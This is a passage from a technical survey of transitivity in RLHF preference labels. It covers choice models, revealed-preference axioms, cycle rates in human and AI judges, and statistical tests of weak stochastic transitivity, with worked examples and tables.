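Their other model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses. Each step down the order multiplies the probability of being chosen by a constant φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the best of three responses gets 57% of choices, the next 29% and the last 14%. In any pair, the better response wins 67% of the time, however much better it is. These pairwise probabilities satisfy strong transitivity but not Bradley–Terry, because the cycle sum for three responses is log 2, or 0.69, rather than 0.

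Tang and Feng compared training methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4-Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, before and after correcting for length.

| Choice model and training data | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 |
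| Multinomial logit, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 |

Mallows-RMJ with the top two of five responses had the highest raw win rate, almost 13 points above DPO. About two thirds of that gain appeared with pairs alone, so that part came from the choice model and not from the larger menu. After the length correction, the gain nearly disappeared, and SimPO, a pairwise variant of DPO, did better at 44.2%. The raw win rate fell slightly when the training data included the top three or four responses instead of the top two.

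A reward model supplied the labels for these results, and because it gives each response one score, its choices satisfy WARP by construction. The results therefore do not show that people's choices from menus fit either choice model. Both choice models assume that the menu affects a choice only through the scores or order of the responses. Neither can represent "cat" and "feline" as near-copies, so neither solves the problem Xu and colleagues identified. Testing for that problem requires adding a near-identical response to a menu and checking whether the odds between the other responses change.

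### Why GARP needs prices and budgets

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies to purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle. If the other bundle cost less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought that bundle and something extra. GARP forbids any loop of revealed preferences that contains a strict one.

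Suppose a shopper has 12 coins to spend on each of two days.

| Day | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Bundle bought | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 meat, 5 tomatoes | 9 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 5 meat, 2 tomatoes | 9 |

Each day the shopper could have bought the other day's bundle and kept 3 coins. Monday's purchase reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle over Tuesday's, and Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite, so the choices violate GARP.

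Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with more goods explains all of them. The function can also be continuous (it has no jumps) and concave (the utility of a mixture of bundles is at least the weighted average of their utilities).

The test can reject data only because it uses prices and assumes that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that, without some such restriction, a constant utility function explains any data, since a person who is indifferent between all options could choose anything. Response data have no prices or budgets, and one response is not a larger quantity of another. The congruence axiom restricts such data only because it assumes that a rejected response is worse than the chosen one.

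Assigning responses artificial prices, such as their length, would not be enough to apply the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because labellers cannot choose half a response. Dziewulski and colleagues show that a consistent shopper can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. With 3 coins, someone who likes two goods equally may buy the one that costs 3 instead of the one that costs 2, because the spare coin could not buy anything else.

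A known quality order could replace the prices used in GARP. Nishimura, Ok and Quah extended the axiom to any set of options for which the researcher can specify that some are better than others. Suppose C is a copy of B with a factual error inserted, so the researcher assumes that B is better. If a labeller chooses A over B and C over A, the choices violate the extended axiom, even though nobody compared B with C. The result depends on the assumed order, so a developer would have to limit that order to clear cases.

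### Testing a language model's own choices

A developer can supply prices and budgets by having the language model itself make spending decisions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such choices to evaluate and train models without human labels. The tester gives the model a role and a context, such as buying groceries or allocating retirement savings, and asks it to divide a budget at stated prices. The tester repeats this many times with different prices, then checks the choices against GARP.

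GARP either holds or fails, so Andrews measures the size of a violation with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. For this index, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP. In the shopping example, each alternative cost 9/12 of the budget, so the CCEI is 0.75 and the proposed training penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.25.

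The index can miss a violation when costs are exactly equal. Suppose that on Tuesday the shopper has 15 coins and buys 6 meat and 3 tomatoes. That bundle would have cost 12 on Monday, exactly what the shopper spent that day, while Monday's bundle costs only 9 on Tuesday, so GARP fails. But any e below 1 removes Monday's revealed preference and breaks the loop, so the CCEI is still 1, the score for perfect consistency.

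Andrews proves that such misses have probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. Other indices are based on how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices. They detect every violation, but they are less convenient as training penalties because their values can jump when a choice changes slightly.

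Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers inconsistencies caused by wording. The proposal has not been tested in a training experiment, and the penalty cannot distinguish good preferences from bad ones. For example, a model that spends every budget entirely on tomatoes has a CCEI of 1, the highest possible score. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as a supplement to RLHF and other training signals.

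Tests of this kind began with older models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of random prices in each of four domains: risky investments, payments now or later, sharing money with another person, and food. With 100 repetitions per domain, the model made 10,000 decisions. Andrews reports that its average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in every domain, and Chen and colleagues found the model more consistent than the 347 people in their parallel experiment.

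Its consistency dropped significantly when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also dropped when they offered 11 fixed options instead of a free choice along the budget line. The second drop is harder to interpret because a consistent shopper can violate GARP when the options are discrete.

The experiments were also a limited test of transitivity. With only two goods, WARP and GARP are equivalent, so any violation shows up as a conflict between two purchases, and checking longer cycles adds nothing. Andrews recommends richer settings, which are easy to run with language models.

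*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model version and the domain. As of March 2026, it had found no study that applied GARP or the strong axiom to language models trained with methods that do not assume transitivity. A high CCEI on grocery budgets is weak evidence that an AI labeller compares responses consistently, because GARP tests consistency only within a context, and judging responses is a different context.

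### Whether Bradley–Terry is stronger than GARP

The same survey calls Bradley–Terry "strictly stronger than GARP", on the grounds that the model imposes stochastic transitivity and a particular form of underlying score. It cites *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), which describes Bradley–Terry as assuming transitive preferences but does not compare it with GARP.

Taken literally, the claim is false. Bradley–Terry describes probabilities of pairwise choices, while GARP describes particular purchases from budgets, and neither implies the other. A labeller who follows Bradley–Terry with p(A,B) = 0.60 and judges that pair twice will give conflicting answers 48% of the time, which violates WARP. Some of the labeller's triples will also be cyclic, which violates the strong axiom. Similarly, a shopper who chose between bundles by the multinomial logit rule would have some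 chance of buying any affordable bundle, and would eventually violate GARP by making a pair of purchases like those on Monday and Tuesday.

In the other direction, a shopper who always buys the bundle with the highest utility satisfies GARP but chooses the better of two bundles with probability 1, which Bradley–Terry cannot produce with finite scores.

The claim becomes correct if we replace GARP with the congruence axiom and apply it to majority preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the scores agree with every majority, so the axiom holds. The axiom does not imply Bradley–Terry, because majorities can be consistent even when the cycle sums are not zero. This comparison is useful for pairwise data, but it restates the difference between WST and Bradley–Terry and does not involve budgets.

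## Counting cycles in human and AI labels

The most direct check for transitivity is to count cycles. For three responses to one prompt, a developer checks whether A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. But the count is easy to misread. Many RLHF datasets have a format that cannot contain a cycle. In the rest, random variation in the labels produces cycles even when the underlying preferences are transitive.

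### Formats that rule out cycles

Anthropic's helpful–harmless data have one pair of responses per prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons, but each has a different prompt, because the prompt is everything said up to that point. The rejected response never appears again, so no three of the roughly 162,000 comparisons form a triangle. Anthropic also left out every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removes many of the close pairs, where people are most likely to contradict themselves.

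A cycle needs at least three answers to the same question, so extra labellers do not help find one when there are only two. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the human labels from the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which four people judged one pair of answers to each of about 650 questions. Those labels show how often people disagree about a pair, but not whether their preferences form cycles.

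The InstructGPT data have more responses per prompt, but all the pairs come from rankings and so cannot form cycles. With one ranking per prompt, the 33,000 training prompts yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons and no cycles. The pairs are also not independent evidence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

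Pairs derived from scores have the same limitation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of its source material comes from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher vote score. Every such pair follows the order of the scores, so they cannot form a cycle.

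| How people gave the labels | Can one labeller's choices show a cycle? | Can majorities show a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt, any number of labellers | No | No |
| One ranking per prompt | No | No |
| One rating or vote score per response | No | No |
| Three or more labellers each rank the same responses | No | Yes |
| Different labellers judge each of the three pairs | No | Yes, with repeated labels |
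| The same labellers judge all three pairs separately | Yes | Yes, with repeated labels |

Votes on Arena compare many language models, but visitors supply their own prompts, so a cycle in the votes would be among models, not among responses to the same prompt.

### Collecting triples

A developer testing for cycles needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with separate and repeated judgments of every pair. The responses should come from the model in training, because judgments of pairs that match a good generator against a bad one can satisfy Bradley–Terry simply because of how the pairs were chosen. The three pairs of a triple should appear far apart in the session, with other prompts between them and the left and right positions chosen at random. Otherwise a labeller may remember the earlier answers and make the third consistent with them.

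The instructions given to labellers also affect what a cycle shows. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes transitivity as a measure of each annotator's consistency, but only for judgments on a fixed criterion. If someone judges two pairs of sentences by grammar and the third by fluency, a cycle does not show that they are inconsistent about either. Amidei considers the measure less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality. However, most RLHF labels are judgments of overall quality, and the reward model has to fit them whichever criterion the labeller used. A developer should therefore run the test with the same instructions that the regular labellers receive.

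A developer can test majority preferences by having many labellers each judge a pair once. To test individual preferences, the same person has to judge all three pairs. That person should also see some pairs twice so that the developer can measure how often people reverse themselves. Repeating a pair many times, as in the lottery experiment that Brown and colleagues reanalysed, is impractical because a labeller would soon recognise a pair of long answers.

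The number of labels depends on how small a majority the developer wants to detect. Suppose the test may wrongly report a majority 5% of the time when the true probability is one half, and should detect a true probability of p 80% of the time. These are the usual error rates, and the number of labels per pair is then about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

| True preference probability | Labels per pair | Labels per triple |
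|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 783 | 2,349 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 582 |
| 0.70 | 47 | 141 |

Detecting a cycle takes even more labels, because all three of its majorities must be detected. If each majority is 55% and has an 80% chance of detection, the chance of detecting all three is only 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,170 labels per pair, or 3,500 per triple.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, paid $62.10 for 2,760 judgments of which of two web pages was more relevant to a query, or about 2 cents each. The average judgment took 34 seconds. At those rates, collecting 2,349 labels for three responses to a single prompt would cost about $53 and take 22 hours of work. A hundred prompts would cost about $5,300 and take 2,200 hours, and skilled labellers reading long answers would cost far more.

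Few developers need that much precision. If majorities in a cycle are only 55%, labellers see the three responses as nearly equal, and ranking them wrongly does little harm. A developer who looks only for majorities of 60% or more needs a quarter as many labels.

### How many cycles chance produces

Most studies collect only one label per pair, or a few, and chance then produces many cycles. Under Bradley–Terry the expected number follows from the scores. Write a, b and c for exp(r(A)), exp(r(B)) and exp(r(C)). If the three labels are independent, the probability that they run A over B, B over C and C over A is

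a/(a + b) × b/(b + c) × c/(c + a) = abc / [(a + b)(b + c)(c + a)].

Under Bradley–Terry, the product rule makes the reverse cycle equally likely, so the chance of a cycle in either direction is twice this expression. Because a + b is at least 2√(ab), and likewise for the other two sums, the denominator is at least 8abc. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most 25%, which it reaches when all three scores are equal and each comparison is a coin flip.

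Weak preferences can produce a cycle rate close to that limit even when they are perfectly consistent. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.60, Bradley–Terry gives 0.692 for p(A,C). The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A then has probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.308 = 0.111. The reverse cycle has probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.692 = 0.111, so the total cycle rate is 22%. The table shows how quickly this rate falls as preferences become clearer, and how it changes when the developer takes the majority of three labels on each pair.

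| p(A,B) and p(B,C) | p(A,C) under Bradley–Terry | Cycles with one label per pair | Cycles with the majority of three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Agreement between labellers can be used to estimate roughly where RLHF data would fall in this table. If the scores in each triple are evenly spaced and different people label the three pairs, the InstructGPT labellers' 72.6% agreement implies a probability of about 0.78 of preferring the higher-scored response in neighbouring pairs, and a cycle rate of about 9%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which implies a cycle rate of about 15%. Finding such rates in single labels would give a developer no reason to doubt Bradley–Terry.

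If labels are independent, a cycle rate clearly above 25% means that at least some triples violate moderate transitivity, because the chance of a cycle is at most 25% when that condition holds. The majorities can still all agree with one ranking, as they do in the earlier example with p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.95 and p(A,C) = 0.55, where 41% of sets of three single labels would form a cycle.

The rate of cycles in the labels can also be close to chance when majority preferences really do form a cycle. If each majority in the cycle is 55%, collecting one label per pair produces a cycle 25.8% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. The rate also depends on who gives the labels. In the Condorcet example with three equal groups, labels from three different people form a cycle a third of the time. If one person labels all three pairs, the rate is zero, because everyone in the example has a transitive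 ranking.

With repeated labels on the same triple, the direction of the cycles is more useful than their number. The log ratio of the two directions' probabilities equals the cycle sum, which is zero under Bradley–Terry. For the circle of 55% majorities, one direction has a probability of 16.6% and the other 9.1%. This comparison is meaningless across different triples with one label per pair, because which response is called A, B or C depends only on the order in which someone listed them. Formal tests use the vote counts on each pair instead.

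Allowing ties raises the rate at which random answers violate transitivity. When a labeller must choose, the three labels can combine in 8 ways, of which 6 are transitive, so random answers would violate transitivity 25% of the time. When the labeller may also declare a tie, Amidei counts 27 combinations, of which 13 are transitive, so the rate would be 52%. Violation rates with and without ties are therefore not comparable.

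### Measured rates in human labels

The clearest human data come from web search. For each of 12 queries, Hui and Berberich took 12 pages, evenly split among three levels of relevance, and collected at least three judgments on each of the 66 pairs. They combined the judgments by majority vote, giving more accurate workers extra weight to break ties, and checked all 220 triples per query for transitivity. When workers had to choose one page, 2,543 of the 2,640 triples were transitive, or 96%, ranging from 91% to 100% across queries. The remaining 97 triples, or 3.7%, were cycles.

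That is far below the 25% expected from coin flips, so the workers clearly shared an order. It is also about what noise would produce under Bradley–Terry if neighbouring pairs had preference probabilities between 0.70 and 0.80, so it is no evidence of real majority cycles. The count is also little help in judging any one worker's consistency, because each worker judged only a small part of the material. On individual consistency, Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study by Carterette and colleagues, in which six trained judges each compared all the pairs in a triple and 99% of the triples were transitive.

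When workers could also call two pages equivalent, only 1,972 of the 2,640 triples (75%) were transitive. Hui and Berberich conclude that such preferences are not transitive in general. Different chance baselines explain only part of the contrast with forced choices, although Amidei suggests they can explain it. On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect transitivity scores 1, the forced choices score 0.85 and the choices with ties score 0.51.

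Of the 668 violations, 530 were triples with two ties and one preference, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, but A better than C. A consistent worker who ignores small differences would give these answers, because A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with only the combined gap large enough to notice. Of the 566 triples without ties, 11 (1.9%) were cycles. Counts of violations are therefore more informative when they report violations involving ties separately from cycles.

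Short arguments are closer to chatbot answers than web pages are. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, published labels for 16,000 pairs of web arguments, with both arguments in each pair taking the same side of a question. Following their example, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) checked a newer set of argument pairs for transitivity. Annotators had labelled all three pairs in 892 triples, and 96.2% of these were transitive. Random labelling errors could explain the cycles in the other 3.8%. If all annotators shared one fixed ranking but gave the wrong answer with probability e on every pair, cycles would occur at a rate of e(1 − e), so an error on one label in 25 would produce about that many cycles.

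There is very little direct evidence on how often human RLHF labels form cycles. None of these studies asked people to judge all three pairs among three chatbot answers, and there appears to be no published cycle rate from such an experiment. Jahan and colleagues have more than a million human preferences, but they tested only AI judges for cycles.

Papers on preference learning often sound more certain about cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as "often present in heterogeneous human feedback" and cites two works. One is Tversky's 1969 study, whose participants chose between gambles and between college applicants. The other, by Munos and colleagues, mainly proposes a training method. Human RLHF labels may well contain cycles, given how much labellers disagree, but nobody has shown how common they are or how many would remain after repeated labelling. The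 data on web pages and arguments suggest that cycles would be uncommon when responses differ clearly in quality. These data are weak evidence about answers sampled from the same model, which are usually closer in quality.

### Measured rates in AI judges

Researchers have tested AI judges more often than human ones, because they can query a model about every pair at little cost. Jahan and colleagues had three models compare long answers to questions, calling each model three times per pair and taking the majority verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 models to judge responses from UltraFeedback. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to AlpacaEval's prompts within four sets of three language models. Yu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval prompts, with answers from seven models to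 each.

| Study | Judge | Reported violations | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | Triples of answers |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | Triples of answers |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Triples of answers |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | UltraFeedback samples |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | UltraFeedback samples |
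| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Prompts, counting near-ties as ties |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25–2.9% | Prompts, ignoring near-ties |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Prompts, counting near-ties as ties |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.25–2.0% | Prompts, ignoring near-ties |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% | Individual responses |

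All of these judges are older models, and the percentages are not on a common scale.

Jahan and colleagues do not report the number of triples, and their denominator is unclear. They describe some triples as "not testable". If the judge prefers B to both A and C, for instance, the comparison between A and C cannot create a cycle. If the researchers left such triples out, a judge that flipped coins would have a violation rate of 50% instead of 25%. If the three answers were also labelled A, B and C at random, the reported range of 4.7% to 15.3% would correspond to only 1.6% to 5.7% of all triples.

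The UltraFeedback results have a similar ambiguity. UltraFeedback's own pairs come from ratings and cannot form cycles, but Tripathi and colleagues collected new pairwise judgments, varying the order in which the responses appeared. They report the percentage of "samples" with a violation. If a sample is a triple, coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of samples. If it is a prompt with four responses, it contains four triples, and coin flips would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of samples. They also name the HelpSteer2 preference dataset as part of the test, but their table has figures only for UltraFeedback.

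The same experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that a judge's preference between two responses not depend on the other responses available. The judge ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of samples for Llama 3 70B and 10.5% for the 8B model. When the replaced response came first in the list instead of last, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The third response's position therefore affects the ranking as well as its content, so the test does not isolate violations of IIA.

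### What counts as a violation

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the measured rate of transitivity violations depended heavily on how ties were treated. They presented each pair in both orders, called the judge twice per order, and averaged its probabilities. When they counted averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity on more than a fifth of prompts in all four sets of models. Without this rule, the rate was never above 2%.

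The small number of strict cycles is not a sign of good judgment, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces one. GPT-3.5-Turbo often favoured an answer because of its position, and averaging over both orders left many of its preferences close to one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small remaining differences reflected other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers.

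GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when the three models it compared were about equally good, as one would expect from noise. On the set with the most similar models, it did so on 68 of about 800 prompts when its instructions asked for a direct choice, and on 153 when they asked it to reason in writing first. A cycle rate therefore depends on the judge, its instructions, the set of responses and the rule for ties.

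Yu and colleagues' figure of 68% looks high next to the others because it measures something different. They draw the seven answers to a question as points, with an arrow for each preference and a two-way arrow when the judge's choice changes with the order of presentation. The figure is the percentage of answers that belong to a group of three or more in which a chain of arrows leads from each answer to every other, excluding groups in which all pairs are tied.

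A single reversal can put every answer in a group. Suppose the judge follows a ranking of seven answers, except that it prefers the seventh to the first. Only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cycles, but the measure is 100%. The measure can also reach 100% without any cycle of strict preferences. If the judge ties each answer with the next one in the ranking and otherwise follows the ranking, the two-way arrows from these ties connect all seven.

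A judge that flipped a coin for every pair, without ties, would put about 96% of answers in such groups. Qwen2.5-Max's 68% is clearly below this chance level, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B is closer to it, at 79% to 83% depending on the source of the questions. Yu and colleagues designed the measure to filter training data for AI judges, and it suits that purpose, but it is not a rate of cyclic triples.

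### Cycles and model rankings

AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues tested whether the choice of baseline matters by ranking 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. 20% of the models kept the same position in all the rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

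With both orders and repeated calls, the overall win rates contained no cycles, so cycles among the models did not cause the change in ranking. The ranking can change without a cycle when the win rates violate strong transitivity, which would require a model that beats another to do at least as well against every baseline. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but which one ranks higher depends on the baseline. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did slightly better against Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%), while GPT-4-Turbo did better against Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%).

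Some of these changes in position are probably noise, since a gap of one percentage point is small for about 800 prompts. Others may come from averaging over prompts, which can produce win rates that violate the Bradley–Terry model even if the judge follows it on each prompt. The number of changed positions alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations from inconsistent judgments.

When the researchers used a single call per comparison, with the answers in random order, one cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. With the full set of calls, the win rates among these three models were all 50% or 51%, so the cycle came from measurement noise among nearly equal models.

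Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the dependence on one baseline. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for answer length in both cases. This modest gain requires many more comparisons, since each new model is compared with all the others instead of one. The researchers therefore also tried matching each new model only with opponents of similar strength. This cut the number of opponents to roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, with almost the same correlation.

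## Testing weak stochastic transitivity

Noise in the labels can produce cycles even when majority preferences are transitive, so counting cycles cannot show whether weak stochastic transitivity (WST) holds. Statistical tests of WST use repeated choices on each pair to separate real majorities from noise. Psychologists first developed these tests for individuals who each made the same choice many times. In RLHF data, the repeated choices usually come from different labellers.

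### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for conditions under which people reliably make intransitive choices. He built five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
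| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose between a and e by the chance of winning. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

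Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. The raw choice shares of six of the eight students violated WST, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected WST for five of them at the 5% level. One student said he chose by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked, he said he didn't think this could make his choices intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

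Because Tversky selected the students, the experiment does not show how common such choices are. It could show only that they occur, and whether it does depends on the statistical test.

Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much less probable the observed choices become when the preference probabilities have to satisfy WST. Suppose someone made n choices on a pair and picked the first option in a share x of them. Forcing that pair's probability to one half costs

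D(x) = 2n [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x))].

A pair's contribution to the test statistic is zero when x is one half, and it grows with n and with the distance of x from one half. Tversky added up the contributions of the pairs that conflicted with WST. For the first student, these pairs were a against e (15%), b against e (40%) and a against d (45%), which contributed 10.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The total of 11.8 is well above 7.8, the 5% critical value of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

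The chi-square distribution is wrong for this problem. If a true probability is exactly one half, the sample share falls on the permitted side about half the time and adds nothing to the test statistic, whereas an ordinary chi-square statistic is almost never zero. Iverson and Falmagne derived the correct distribution in 1985, and *Transitivity of preferences* reports that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Tversky's statistic was also too large for some students, because he measured the distance to the order a, b, c, d, e even when another order fitted better. For the first student, the order b, c, d, e, a lowers the statistic to 9.3.

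### Why a violation does not show that a person is intransitive

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also object to what Tversky inferred from a violation of WST. A person can violate WST while holding a transitive ranking at every moment, as the labeller with three states of mind does. Their example is a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion, recommends abandoning WST as a model of one person's transitive preferences.

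The researchers instead tested whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. For five options, this means checking the triangle inequalities. They reanalysed data from more than 20 studies, many of them designed to provoke intransitive choices. Of 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people, 12 fell outside the limits of the mixture model. Only four of those did so significantly, and that four is about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. The choices of six of Tversky's eight students fell outside the limits, but only one student's clearly did so by more than chance.

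They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as film rentals. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, and did so in both cash sets. That student's choices contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples in the two sets, while another student's contained 55 and were consistent with the model. The number of cycles was therefore a poor guide to whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices.

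These results show that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weaker than psychologists had believed. They do not establish that people are transitive, because a mixture that includes some intransitive states could fit the same data. To check the power of their test, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 random sets of probabilities that the mixture model does not allow. The test rejected the model in 77% of cases. But random sets often violate the model by a wide margin, so the test may miss milder violations more often.

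A later experiment, Birnbaum (2021), did find intransitive individuals. It presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, and estimated each person's error rates separately from their preferences. Most of the 22 participants were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. The gambles were designed to expose people who choose whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome, so intransitivity may be less common with other material.

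The critique implies that a WST violation in pooled RLHF labels does not prove that the labellers were irrational. Developers can still usefully test those labels for WST, because a reward model has to fit the pooled preferences.

### What follows from failing to reject WST

Classical tests take WST as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. In the likelihood-ratio test for three responses, if the sample majorities form a cycle, the best-fitting transitive model replaces the weakest majority with a tie. The test statistic D measures how much this replacement worsens the fit to the data, and its 5% critical value is 2.71. The test can reject WST only if each of the three majorities is too large to be due to chance.

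Suppose 20 labellers judge each pair, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 13 labels to 7. The sample is a Condorcet cycle, but the test statistic D is 1.83, so the test does not reject WST. If the true majorities in a cycle are all 60%, the test detects the violation less than 2% of the time with 20 labels per pair, and about 24% of the time with 100. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that a small dataset satisfies WST.

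*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the classical test's hypotheses, so the null hypothesis is that WST does not hold. Rejecting this null is positive evidence that majority preferences are transitive. With too few labels, Toyoda's test usually fails to confirm WST, whereas the classical test usually fails to reject it.

### Toyoda's test step by step

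The test needs n independent labels on every pair. Suppose labellers choose A over B in 60% of comparisons, B over C in 65% and A over C in 70%. The test first calculates the penalty D for removing each majority.

| Pair | Share | D with 100 labels per pair | D with 20 labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 4.03 | 0.81 |
| B over C | 0.65 | 9.14 | 1.83 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 16.46 | 3.29 |

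The second step is to find the violation of WST that fits the data best. In one possible cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The first two majorities already point that way, so only the majority for A over C has to be removed, which lowers twice the log-likelihood by 16.46 with 100 labels per pair. In the reverse cycle, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. This requires removing the majorities for A over B and for B over C, which lowers twice the log-likelihood by 4.03 + 9.14 = 13.17. The statistic is the smaller of the two reductions, about 13.2.

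The statistic, 13.2, exceeds the 5% critical value of 4.23, so the test rejects the hypothesis that WST fails. With 20 labels per pair, the same shares give values of 3.29 and 2.63. The statistic is the smaller value, about 2.6, which is too low to confirm WST. About 33 labels per pair would be enough at these shares.

In general, for a triple i, j, k, write r₁ and r₂ for the shares of i over j and j over k, and r₃ for the share of k over i. The statistic is

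T = min over all triples of min(sum of D(r) for the r below ½, sum of D(r) for the r above ½).

The critical value comes from the case in which a false confirmation is most likely. In this case A ties with B, B ties with C, and labellers always choose C over A, which violates WST. To confirm WST by mistake, the test must see apparent majorities for B over A, for C over B, or for both. Each tied pair has an even chance of landing on that side, so one pair does so half the time and both do a quarter of the time. With a large number of labels, the probability of a false confirmation is therefore

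½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c),

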